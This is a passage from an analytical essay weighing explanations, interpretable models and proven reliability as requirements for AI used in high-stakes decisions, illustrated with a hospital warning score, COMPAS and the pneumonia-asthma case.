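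His third step concerns mistakes discovered later. A person affected by a decision may accept the facts behind it and still dispute the reasoning, but to do that she has to know what the reasoning was. To stop a system from failing again, developers also need to know why it failed. Sometimes the cause is obvious from the outputs alone, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. But if the ward's system kept missing patients whose nurses wrote few notes, the hospital might study the missed cases for months without thinking to check how many notes each patient had.

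Buijsman admits that this step may be partly wishful thinking. Developers who know why a neural network made a mistake often have no precise way to repair it, and can only retrain it on different data and see whether the fault goes away. Even then, knowing the cause would help the hospital, which could warn its nurses not to rely on the system for patients with few notes.

### Professionals who must give reasons

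Other arguments for explanations do not depend on better outcomes. Most focus on the person affected by the decision. Buijsman describes several, including Vredenburgh's view that people need explanations to argue for their own interests and get mistakes corrected. These arguments also support giving explanations to operators, because operators usually have to explain the decision to others. Chan, in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), argues that doctors cannot fully respect a patient's dignity and autonomy unless they can explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. A doctor who knows only that the computer recommended an operation has little to tell a patient who asks why he needs it. A caseworker who stopped a family's benefits because of a score would have the same difficulty if a judge asked for the reason.

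This argument is strongest where the AI's output is the main reason for the decision. The nurse could justify phoning the doctor by citing a pulse of 112 and fast breathing, and nobody would need to know how the model had weighed them. But if a patient looked well and she moved him to intensive care only because of the alert, she would have no reasons of her own to give.

The argument also requires explanations to be faithful. An unfaithful explanation might still improve an operator's decisions, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights. But if she repeated it in court, she would give a false account of why she acted, probably without knowing it. Critics of explanation requirements often point out that people also give imperfect accounts of their own decisions. Buijsman replies that other people can at least examine those accounts and decide whether they agree. That is a fair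 defence of asking for reasons, but a court can also cross-examine a doctor about what she really relied on, which it cannot do with a list of feature attributions.

Many specialists think human oversight is ineffective without explanations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* (2025) asked a panel of 30 AI experts whether effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability, and 77% disagreed. Several warned that people who don't know how a system reached its conclusions end up rubber-stamping them. One dissenter, Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, called explainability "a fallacy," arguing that AI reasoning has become about as complex as the human brain. The vote shows that support for explainability is common among people who work on AI strategy, but it is not evidence that explanations prevent rubber-stamping. An expert could also value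 both oversight and explanations without wanting a law to require explanations in every case.

### What people want when the stakes are high

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 150 members of the public in the United States about a stronger demand, that an AI system should reason as a person would. They described three imaginary systems. The first could not accurately explain how it reached its output. The second explained itself accurately, but its reasoning could feel foreign. The third explained itself accurately and reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. Participants chose between them for 16 kinds of task, assuming all three were equally accurate.

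A clear majority preferred the humanlike system for 5 of the 16 tasks, including decisions about bail, military targets and who should receive scarce medical care. These tasks involve moral judgement as well as prediction, which may be why people wanted to recognise the reasoning. For flagging credit card fraud, more people preferred the system whose reasoning was foreign but accurately explained.

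Participants also rated, from 0 to 5, how much various qualities would affect their trust in an AI system. They rated a clear, understandable explanation 0.80 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. The increase was 0.65 for accuracy and 0.37 for deciding as the participant would want.

The survey has much the same weakness as the one from 1981. Keswani and colleagues made the systems equally accurate, so participants didn't have to decide whether to give up some accuracy for an explanation, which is the choice that makes an explanation requirement controversial. Their participants were also members of the public imagining these decisions, rather than operators who make them. Both surveys show that people want explanations, which matters if they would otherwise refuse to use a good system, but not that people make better decisions once they have them.

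### Whether current explanations explain

Buijsman concedes that current methods have a poor record. In most of the trials he cites, feature attributions and counterfactuals did little or nothing to improve people's reliance on AI or their decisions. Written explanations may not do much better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they did not measurably help people tell correct from incorrect advice.

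He points out that participants who received these explanations were also no better at predicting what the system would do with new inputs. On most philosophical accounts, someone who understands an explanation of something can predict it better. He therefore infers that the methods failed to explain the systems, not that explanations are useless. In his view, the trials provide little evidence about what would happen if operators understood the systems.

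This inference assumes that prediction is a good test of the understanding an operator needs, but the test may be too strict. A nurse who learns that extra note-taking triggered one alert understands enough to discount that alert, even if she couldn't predict the system's output for the next patient. Some newer explanations may also pass the test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, language models' explanations made their behaviour easier for other models to predict, though people might not predict it as well.

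The inference also assumes that understanding a system helps people rely on it well. Someone judging hotel reviews could learn exactly which words made the system call a review deceptive, but if she doesn't know whether liars use those words, she will be no better at spotting the system's mistakes. Operators usually know more about their work than volunteers know about fake reviews, so they might gain more from the same explanation. To find out, researchers would have to give operators an explanation, confirm that they understood the system better, and then measure whether they caught more of its errors. Without such trials, the argument is too easy to defend, because its supporters can dismiss any explanation that fails as not a real explanation.

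Finally, explanations help only if people's problem is that they don't understand the model. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment with hotel reviews. Participants who knew the model's accuracy were better at judging when to rely on it than those who saw heat maps, a form of feature attribution. An accuracy figure doesn't show how a model works, so these participants did better without understanding it. But accuracy figures don't fully solve the problem either. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when they believed it was 95% accurate, and still 75% of the time when they believed it was only 60% accurate.

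Buijsman does not call for a ban on opaque systems. He accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results, despite being hard for people to use, there is no outcome-based reason to replace it with a less accurate system that can be explained. He treats the lack of an explanation as a strong reason to look for a better arrangement, such as giving the AI a different role in the decision. His argument gives even less support to a rule that accepts any explanation, since a supplier could comply by adding the feature attributions that he thinks have failed. A rule based on his reasoning would require the supplier to show that operators understand the system better with the explanation than without it.

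## The case for requiring models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models, not on the better explanations of opaque models that Buijsman hopes for. She also argues that explaining an opaque model afterwards can make matters worse.

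### What goes wrong with explaining afterwards

Her first argument is logical. Suppose a supplier builds a simple model to explain the complicated one behind the ward's alerts. If the simple model matched the complicated one for every patient, the hospital wouldn't need the complicated one. So if the hospital still needs it, the explanation must be wrong for some patients. Even if the explanation is right for 90% of patients, the nurse can't tell which patients are in the other 10%. Rudin concludes that the nurse can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

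That conclusion is a little hasty. The nurse already acts on alerts that are right only 40% of the time, so an explanation that is right 90% of the time might still help her. But she rarely finds out whether an explanation was accurate, though she usually learns whether the patient deteriorated, so she can't learn when to doubt the explanations. The argument also applies mainly to explanations that imitate the whole model. An explanation such as "If the pulse had been 100, there would have been no alert" can be exactly true, and the hospital can check it by running the model again with that pulse. Experiments are needed to measure how often post-hoc explanations mislead people in practice.

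An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model of COMPAS scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Courts could not easily settle the question, because the company that makes COMPAS keeps the formula secret. Rudin counts both secret and complicated models as black boxes, although publishing a secret formula may be enough to make it readable.

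Other explanations leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog that look almost identical, although one marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other marks the evidence for "transverse flute".

Her last complaint is about incentives. A company can charge for a secret or complicated model, but would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. If the law requires only an explanation, the company can keep selling the opaque model, attach an explanation of doubtful quality, and have an excuse not to look for a readable model.

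### A score the nurse can add up

A points score is one of the simplest interpretable models. Each fact about the patient adds or subtracts a few points, and the total determines what to do. The table shows an invented score for the man on the ward. At five points or more, the nurse should call the doctor on duty, and at eight or more, the hospital's emergency team.

| Item | Points | As first entered | After correction |
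|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate 22 or more | 2 | 24: 2 points | 24: 2 points |
| Pulse 110 or more | 2 | 112: 2 points | 112: 2 points |
| Temperature 38.5°C or more | 2 | 39.7: 2 points | 37.9: 0 points |
| Upper blood pressure below 100 | 2 | 118: 0 points | 118: 0 points |
| Age 65 or over | 1 | 67: 1 point | 67: 1 point |
| Surgery in the past three days | 1 | Yes: 1 point | Yes: 1 point |
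| **Total** | | **8: emergency team** | **6: doctor on duty** |

The nurse took his temperature an hour ago and remembers 37.9, so she realizes that somebody has swapped two digits. She takes two points off the score and calls the doctor instead of the emergency team. She could have spotted the same error on an opaque system's screen, but she would have had to run the system again to learn whether it changed the result.

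She can also allow for things the score leaves out. If the man had just walked back from the bathroom, she might discount his pulse, which would bring him down to four points, and measure it again in ten minutes. Rudin thinks opaque models make this kind of adjustment very hard. COMPAS, for example, doesn't include how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out.

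Short models also give people fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. For the ward's score, which needs six entries, the figure would be about 6%.

Doctors have written points scores by hand for decades, but a computer can now choose the items and points from data. The methods Rudin describes look for the model with the lowest value of

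error + λ × size

where error measures how badly the model fits past cases, size is the number of rules or items, and λ (lambda) sets the price of each one. In the version for rules, error is the share of past cases the model gets wrong. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut that share by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Finding the best model is a hard computing problem, because the number of possible combinations is enormous.

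One such program, CORELS, produced three rules for predicting whether someone in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that they are as accurate as COMPAS. That is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, though both may be too inaccurate to help decide who goes to jail.

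### What a readable model showed about asthma

The best-known case for readable models comes from pneumonia care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

Neural networks were best at predicting which patients would die. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk of death to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

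A third model, made of readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The data did show this, because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner.

The model's predictions were therefore accurate for asthma patients under the usual care. But the hospitals wanted to use those predictions to decide who should get that care. If they had sent asthma patients home as low-risk, they would have taken away the treatment that made them low-risk.

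The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could fix that by changing one number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a newer kind of readable model, called an additive model. It has a graph for each input, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and adds up the results. Theirs covered 14,199 patients and used 46 inputs, with ten more graphs for pairs of inputs. The asthma pattern was there again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, perhaps for the same reason. Another graph exposed an oddity in the records. They listed a heart rate of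 zero for 91% of patients because the hospitals had entered zero when the rate was normal or unmeasured.

The case shows how much experts can learn by reading a model before anyone uses it. It is weaker evidence about operators, since no nurse could work through 56 graphs during a night shift. A hospital could miss bad patterns if it tried to get the same benefit more easily, by training a readable model to find them and then correcting an opaque one. In a later talk, summarised in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody had known, because the rule-based model happened not to learn it.

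### Why accurate simple models may exist

It may seem lucky that a few rules can match a complicated model. Rudin's explanation is that most data allow many different models to do about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within some small margin, ε (epsilon), of the best model's error:

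error(model) ≤ error(best model) + ε

If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes this argument more exact by treating all possible models as points in a space, with similar models close together. If every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ (delta), then any ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model, which is accurate because it lies in the set. If four separate balls fit, there are at least four accurate simple models.

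Nobody can measure the whole set for a complicated problem, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers the rule of thumb that the set is probably large if several very different methods perform about equally well.

The proof assumes that a simple model is always nearby, which may be false for a given problem. A model that is "simple" in the mathematical sense may also be a shorter equation that a nurse still couldn't follow. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) traces the effect to noise in the world, which suggests that the argument should work best for outcomes that are hard to predict, such as whether a person will be arrested again. That depends on much that no database records, so many models do about equally well. The argument should be weaker for a task like recognizing a dog in a photograph, where the answer is usually clear from the image and a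 crude model is less likely to match a good one.

A large Rashomon set also has a drawback, because two equally accurate scores may rate the man on the ward differently. Whether the nurse gets an alert then depends partly on which score the hospital picked. Rudin sees having a choice as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, but the patient might reasonably ask why they didn't pick the other one.

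### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as age and pulse. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that switching methods changed performance by at most 1% when the data stayed the same. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions far more than switching methods did. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead, which was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize.

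Two large hospital studies had more mixed results. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays. NEWS, a points score that nurses can work out by hand, did better than Epic's Deterioration Index but clearly worse than eCART, which combines many decision trees. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, found a similar gap between NEWS and eCART across 1.77 million admissions. Outside medicine, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) also reports a real loss in performance from using a readable additive model.

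| Comparison | Readable model (AUC) | Opaque or secret model (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Deterioration on the ward (Edelson and colleagues) | 0.829 | Epic 0.808, eCART 0.895 |
| Deterioration on the ward (Churpek and colleagues) | 0.766 | 0.834 |
| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* | 0.900 | 0.917 |

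Edelson and colleagues found that, at the higher of two alert levels, eCART caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS while raising alerts for 4,809 fewer patients. But eCART uses 97 inputs, including blood tests and trends over time, while NEWS uses only a few routine observations, so some of the difference must come from the extra information. A fairer test would give the same 97 inputs to a readable model, such as Caruana's. An independent comparison would also be useful, because Edelson and Churpek helped to develop eCART.

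Other recent work mostly finds that interpretable models lose little accuracy on tabular data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but by a limited margin. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed for interpretability that matched or beat opaque models on two datasets and fell behind some of them on two others. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but says that deep neural networks generally do best where data are plentiful.

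Rudin is therefore right that nobody should assume a simple model will be much less accurate than a complex one. But calling the trade-off a "myth" is too strong, because simple models are sometimes less accurate, and a hospital can learn by how much only by building both kinds.

### Images, language and agents

Nobody can write a points score for a chest scan, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin replies that image models can be interpretable in a different way, and describes neural networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of their training images. Such a network might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. The comparison produces the label, so it is not a post-hoc explanation. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones. But the network also learns how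 to measure resemblance, so a radiologist could see that it had matched a shadow to a tumour in a training image without knowing why it rated them as similar.

Building readable models is harder still for language. The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs present in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They trained it with a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand, and it can trace any passage it writes to concepts, to words in the prompt and to training data. They report that this approach carries a small penalty that doesn't grow as models get larger. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average test scores of similar-sized open models trained with two to 16 times as much computing power.

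The company reported these results itself, and it compared Steerling-8B with small models rather than the most capable ones. Some of the model's computation also bypasses the named concepts. Steerling-8B may be much easier to inspect than other language models, but a person still couldn't work through how its eight billion parameters produce a sentence, as the nurse can with her score.

General-purpose agents, which might search records, write code and send messages in one job, are even harder to make simple enough to read because they have no fixed list of inputs to assign points to. Rudin says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her examples come from medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, where each model is used to answer one narrow question.

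### Trusting a model because it is clear

Even where a readable model exists, operators may not use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some people saw a model that used two facts about each apartment, and others saw a model that used eight. Half of each group saw the formula, and half saw only the predicted price. The researchers chose apartments for which the models' predictions were almost always the same, so only the presentation differed.

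In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although following them more closely would have improved their estimates.

The experiment also included an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result.

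The harm disappeared in the third experiment, where people made their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but a message pointing out the unusual mix of rooms largely removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the apartment. A nurse on the ward who is busy adding up points might also fail to notice that the patient looks grey.

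The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so nurses might do better with a score they use every night. The experiments still count against the idea that operators will catch a model's mistakes just because they can read it. The researchers, though, saw from the formula that it would overvalue bathrooms, much as the pneumonia team had spotted the asthma rule, and they used this to design the odd apartment.

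### What Rudin would require

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Going by Edelson and colleagues' figures, this rule would bar a hospital from using Epic's index, because NEWS, an interpretable score, performs better. The hospital could use eCART until somebody built an interpretable model that matched it.

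Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Rudin sets no margin for "equally well", so a supplier and a regulator could argue over whether 0.900 matches 0.917. The supplier would also have to show that no equally good readable model exists, and failing once to build one is weak evidence of that. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient will deteriorate, it found no stable ranking of the methods, so a supplier would have to try several. Some of the methods that produce the simplest models also took much longer to train. Rudin answers that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for readable models that anyone may then use.

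Her weaker proposal would make suppliers of black-box models report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This fits the mixed evidence better, because a hospital could see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a readable model and decide whether to accept the loss. Neither proposal would rule out an opaque model that is clearly more accurate than any readable one, so a hospital that wants to use such a model needs some other reason to trust it.

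## The case for requiring proven reliability instead

One reason to trust an opaque model is that testing has shown that it works. A regulator who took this view would require the supplier of the ward's alerts to prove how often they are right, and would leave explanations optional. Most defenders of this position assume that accurate systems lead to good decisions, an assumption Buijsman attacks. But their arguments differ and would lead to different rules.

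### Treatments nobody can explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They trust these drugs because patients who take them get better, and London thinks hospitals should choose AI systems on the same basis.

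He adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they had a theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually disproved the theory. About half of all drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail, though most had a plausible theory behind them.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects that a diagnostic system is more like the doctor who prescribes a drug than like the drug itself. The doctor may not know how lithium works, but she can say why she chose it for this patient. London could reply that her reason is largely that lithium has helped similar patients, and that the nurse could say something similar about the alert. This answer is only partial, because the doctor makes a diagnosis, which her colleagues can question, before she relies on the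 drug's record. On the ward, the system picks the patient, and if he looks well, the nurse has only the system's record to rely on.

The comparison also holds only if companies test AI as thoroughly as they test drugs. A drug trial measures whether patients do better. Checking an AI system's predictions against old records doesn't measure that, so London wants trials that compare AI systems with usual care.

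Unlike Caruana's team, he takes the asthma case to show why hospitals should use each system only for the decisions it has been tested on. That restriction would have protected the asthma patients if the hospital had noticed that deciding whom to send home is different from predicting deaths under the usual care. A trial of the new use would also have exposed the problem, but only by sending some patients with asthma home.

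### A reliable process

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) supports this kind of trust with a theory called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing a system's result if it came from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable in this sense, a doctor is justified in believing that the dose on her screen is right, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

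Reliability here means more than a good test score. Durán and Jongsma adopt four kinds of evidence for it:

- developers have checked the program against known solutions and against experimental data
- they have tested whether its results come from real features of the problem or from quirks of the model
- the methods behind it have a record of success or failure elsewhere
- experts in the field have judged it sound.

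The last item can rule out systems that might pass the others. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might score well on a test but would still fail the last item, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of crime.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot replace proven reliability as a reason to trust a system. If a second program explains the ward's alerts, the nurse needs a reason to believe that program, and if that reason is another explanation, she needs a reason to believe that one too. Buijsman replies that the chain can stop early, because many explanation methods are simple enough to understand and some of their claims, such as counterfactuals, can be checked directly. So the argument works against taking an explanation on trust, but not against explanations in general.

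Durán and Jongsma also leave some room for explanations. They say their theory does not require transparency, by which they mean making a model's workings interpretable. But later in the same paper they propose transparency as a further sign of reliability, and even call it necessary, though not sufficient. They do not say how these claims fit together.

They are clearer that believing a result doesn't settle what to do about it. Their example is a system that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Two doctors who both believe the prediction and want to be safe might still disagree, with one giving antibiotics at once and the other waiting for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. A doctor still has to make the choice, and she needs to know the risks of each treatment more than how the model works.

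### The standard for people

One argument for accepting reliability from machines is that we already accept it from people. Durán and Jongsma attribute this argument to Zerilli and colleagues (2019), who denied that medical AI has to be more transparent than human decision-makers and doubted that anyone can effectively inspect a human decision. For example, an experienced nurse who calls the doctor because a patient "doesn't look right" may be unable to say what she noticed, but her colleagues listen to her because she has been right before.

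It is reasonable to hold a machine to a higher standard than a nurse, because a fault in a popular product can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, while a nurse's bad habit endangers only her own patients. But this supports stricter testing at least as well as it supports requiring explanations.

### False assurance about single cases

Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health care, and her colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods of explaining AI decisions are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection against bias when a clinician is deciding about an individual patient.

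If a heat map highlights the lower part of the left lung on a chest scan, a doctor who sees a shadow there will probably assume that the system detected it too. But the map would look the same if the system had reacted to the edge of a rib in that area. As Buijsman notes, heat maps show which areas influence a model's output but not why, and people tend to fill the gap with their own concepts. The doctor may become more confident without learning whether the system was right.

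*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a related problem with LIME, a common feature attribution method. LIME fits a straight-line model to the opaque model's behaviour around one case. A straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere, so two rejected loan applicants may get different explanations from the same model. This isn't necessarily an error, because a complicated model may really treat the two applicants differently. But a loan officer who learns from one explanation that debt matters more than income can't assume the same about the next applicant.

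Explanations are still useful despite both criticisms. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which summarises a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. An auditor can look for patterns across thousands of explanations, while the doctor has only one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends them for clinicians too, arguing that even an approximate explanation can improve a clinician's working understanding of a system and make the decisions they reach with it more accurate. Experiments with operators will be needed to settle that disagreement.

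### Other routes to the same goals

In 2020, Krishnan argued that each goal people have in wanting explanations can be met without them, as Buijsman recounts. If the goal is a justified belief, reliability provides it, as Durán and Jongsma also hold. If the goal is to prevent discrimination, a hospital can compare the system's results for different groups of patients and examine its training data. This is a strong point, because a single explanation rarely reveals discrimination. But the comparison works only for groups that somebody has thought to compare, and it needs enough patients in each.

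Krishnan also considers how an operator should combine a system's output with other evidence. She thinks the operator only needs to know which facts the system relies on. Suppose the alert is based on how often nurses have written notes, and the nurse is worried because the man looks grey. These are separate signs of trouble, so the alert should make the nurse more confident that something is wrong. It should add less to her confidence if she and the system are both going by his pulse.

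Buijsman replies that disagreements are harder. When two doctors look at the same facts and reach different conclusions, each asks the other for reasons, and a list of the facts they both used won't settle the matter. Krishnan's solution also includes some of what the other side wants. Developers may be able to find out which facts a system relies on by testing it, without following its calculations, but telling the nurse what they found gives her part of an explanation.

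### Decisions that should stay with people

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the usual demand for explanations from AI is misdirected. We expect people to explain only the decisions that call for an explanation, usually because they could harm somebody, and Robbins thinks the same should apply to AI. Nobody needs to know why a program chose a move in the board game Go, but a bank owes people a reason when it refuses them a loan.

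Robbins concludes that a bank should not use machine learning to make that decision, though it could still automate the decision with rules that people have written. His view is therefore stricter than an explanation requirement, which would let the bank keep its model if it acceptably explained each refusal.

Robbins argues that explainable machine learning defeats its own purpose, which is the "catch" in his title. In his view, an explanation helps only someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision. But if the bank knows that, it can write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without machine learning.

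This goes too far. Babic and colleagues point out that a law school could decide to judge applicants only by their university grades and admission test scores, and still not know how much weight to give each. A model could learn the best weights from data. Buijsman adds that people can often recognise a good decision without being able to write down rules for making one, as a passenger can tell a good driver from a bad one.

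The rest of Robbins's argument doesn't depend on the catch, but it is hard to apply where a system only advises, because the same software could pass his test with one patient and fail it with the next. If the nurse can cite the man's pulse and breathing, the decision is hers, and Robbins has no obvious reason to object to the alert. If she calls because of the red mark alone, the system has in effect decided for her.

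### Good reasons, whatever the cause

Babic and colleagues propose that people affected by AI should have a right to a justification instead of an explanation. They rely on a philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which actually move somebody to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, a man who may have caught a disease donates blood to find out, because that is less trouble than seeing his doctor. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

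Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are meant to give something like a motivating reason and usually fail to. A justification has to give only normative reasons, which people can supply without knowing what happened inside the model. They compare this to an American appeals court, where the judges ask whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and don't normally try to work out what she was actually thinking.

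The argument's main example is an algorithm that ranks patients waiting for a kidney. A patient called Tom is low on the list and asks why. The people in charge should answer by weighing how badly he needs the organ, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how he compares with other patients, while respecting limits such as never counting race. Suppose the list has 100 patients. Fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health. If the algorithm gives the first 50 places to the white patients, and Tom is Black and 57th, it is hard to see what could justify his place, and people can tell from the ranking that something is wrong without examining how the model works.

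In this example, the injustice is visible in the ranking as a whole. If race had moved Tom down only a few places, the hospital could probably find respectable medical reasons for his position, which would hide the real cause. An appeals court has the same weakness, and Babic and colleagues accept that a judge's motive would matter if there were evidence of a bribe.

Another of their examples weakens their argument. To show that understanding a system doesn't always produce trust, they imagine a readable algorithm for allocating organs that is fair except that it penalises anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood the algorithm would indeed trust it less, but they would be right to, because reading it would have shown them the fault.

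Justifiability suits decisions about who should get something scarce, but it helps less when an operator has to judge whether a prediction is true. If the man on the ward looks well, the only good reason to call the doctor is that such alerts are often right, which is a claim about reliability. Babic and colleagues require a model to be reliable as well as justifiable before anyone trusts it, so somebody still has to prove its reliability.

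### What proof costs

Suppose a system makes mistakes at an unknown rate p, and testers try it on n independent cases. It has a chance of 1 − p of getting any one case right, so its chance of getting them all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the testers see no mistakes, they can rule out every error rate that would have made such a clean run very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%. The highest error rate they cannot rule out is therefore the one for which

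(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Testers who want to show that a system makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 cases therefore need about 3,000 cases without a mistake (2,995 by the exact equation). A single mistake raises the number to more than 4,700. Even a system that makes one mistake in 10,000 cases has about a one-in-four chance of making one in the first 3,000.

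For the invented ward, the mistake that matters most is missing a patient who deteriorates. The current system misses ten of every 50 such patients. Suppose a supplier offers a system that it claims misses far fewer. This claim can be tested only on patients who deteriorate, and the ward has 50 of them per 1,000 patient-nights. The table is based on a ward with 30 beds, all full.

| Claim to prove | Deteriorating patients needed, with none missed | Time on one ward |
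|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 1 in 20 | 60 | 40 nights |
| Misses fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 | 200 nights |
| Misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5½ years |
| Misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 55 years |

A hundred such wards working together could collect 3,000 cases in about three weeks, so proof is practical where the event is common and hospitals share data. Churpek and colleagues had data on 1.77 million admissions. Proving the same reliability for a smaller group takes longer. If one patient in 20 has kidney disease, testing the system on 3,000 deteriorating patients with kidney disease requires about 60,000 deteriorations overall. Hospitals may also have to repeat the test after the model is updated.

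The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Ten nights with the same patient do not count as ten independent tests, and neither do 50 patients whose readings all come from one faulty monitor.

Testing also shows how reliable a system will be in use only if the mix of cases stays the same. Suppose a system passes a test of 3,000 cases, and the hospital then starts admitting a new kind of patient. These patients make up 2% of cases, and the system is wrong about them 20% of the time. Those errors alone bring the error rate to 4 in 1,000, four times the limit the test seemed to establish. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that reliability varies from place to place. Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

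Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that one of the real problems with opacity is that it can make it harder to ensure that a model works outside the setting in which it was developed. A hospital that has only test results may not learn where a system performs poorly until it fails, but could predict this if it knew what the system relies on.

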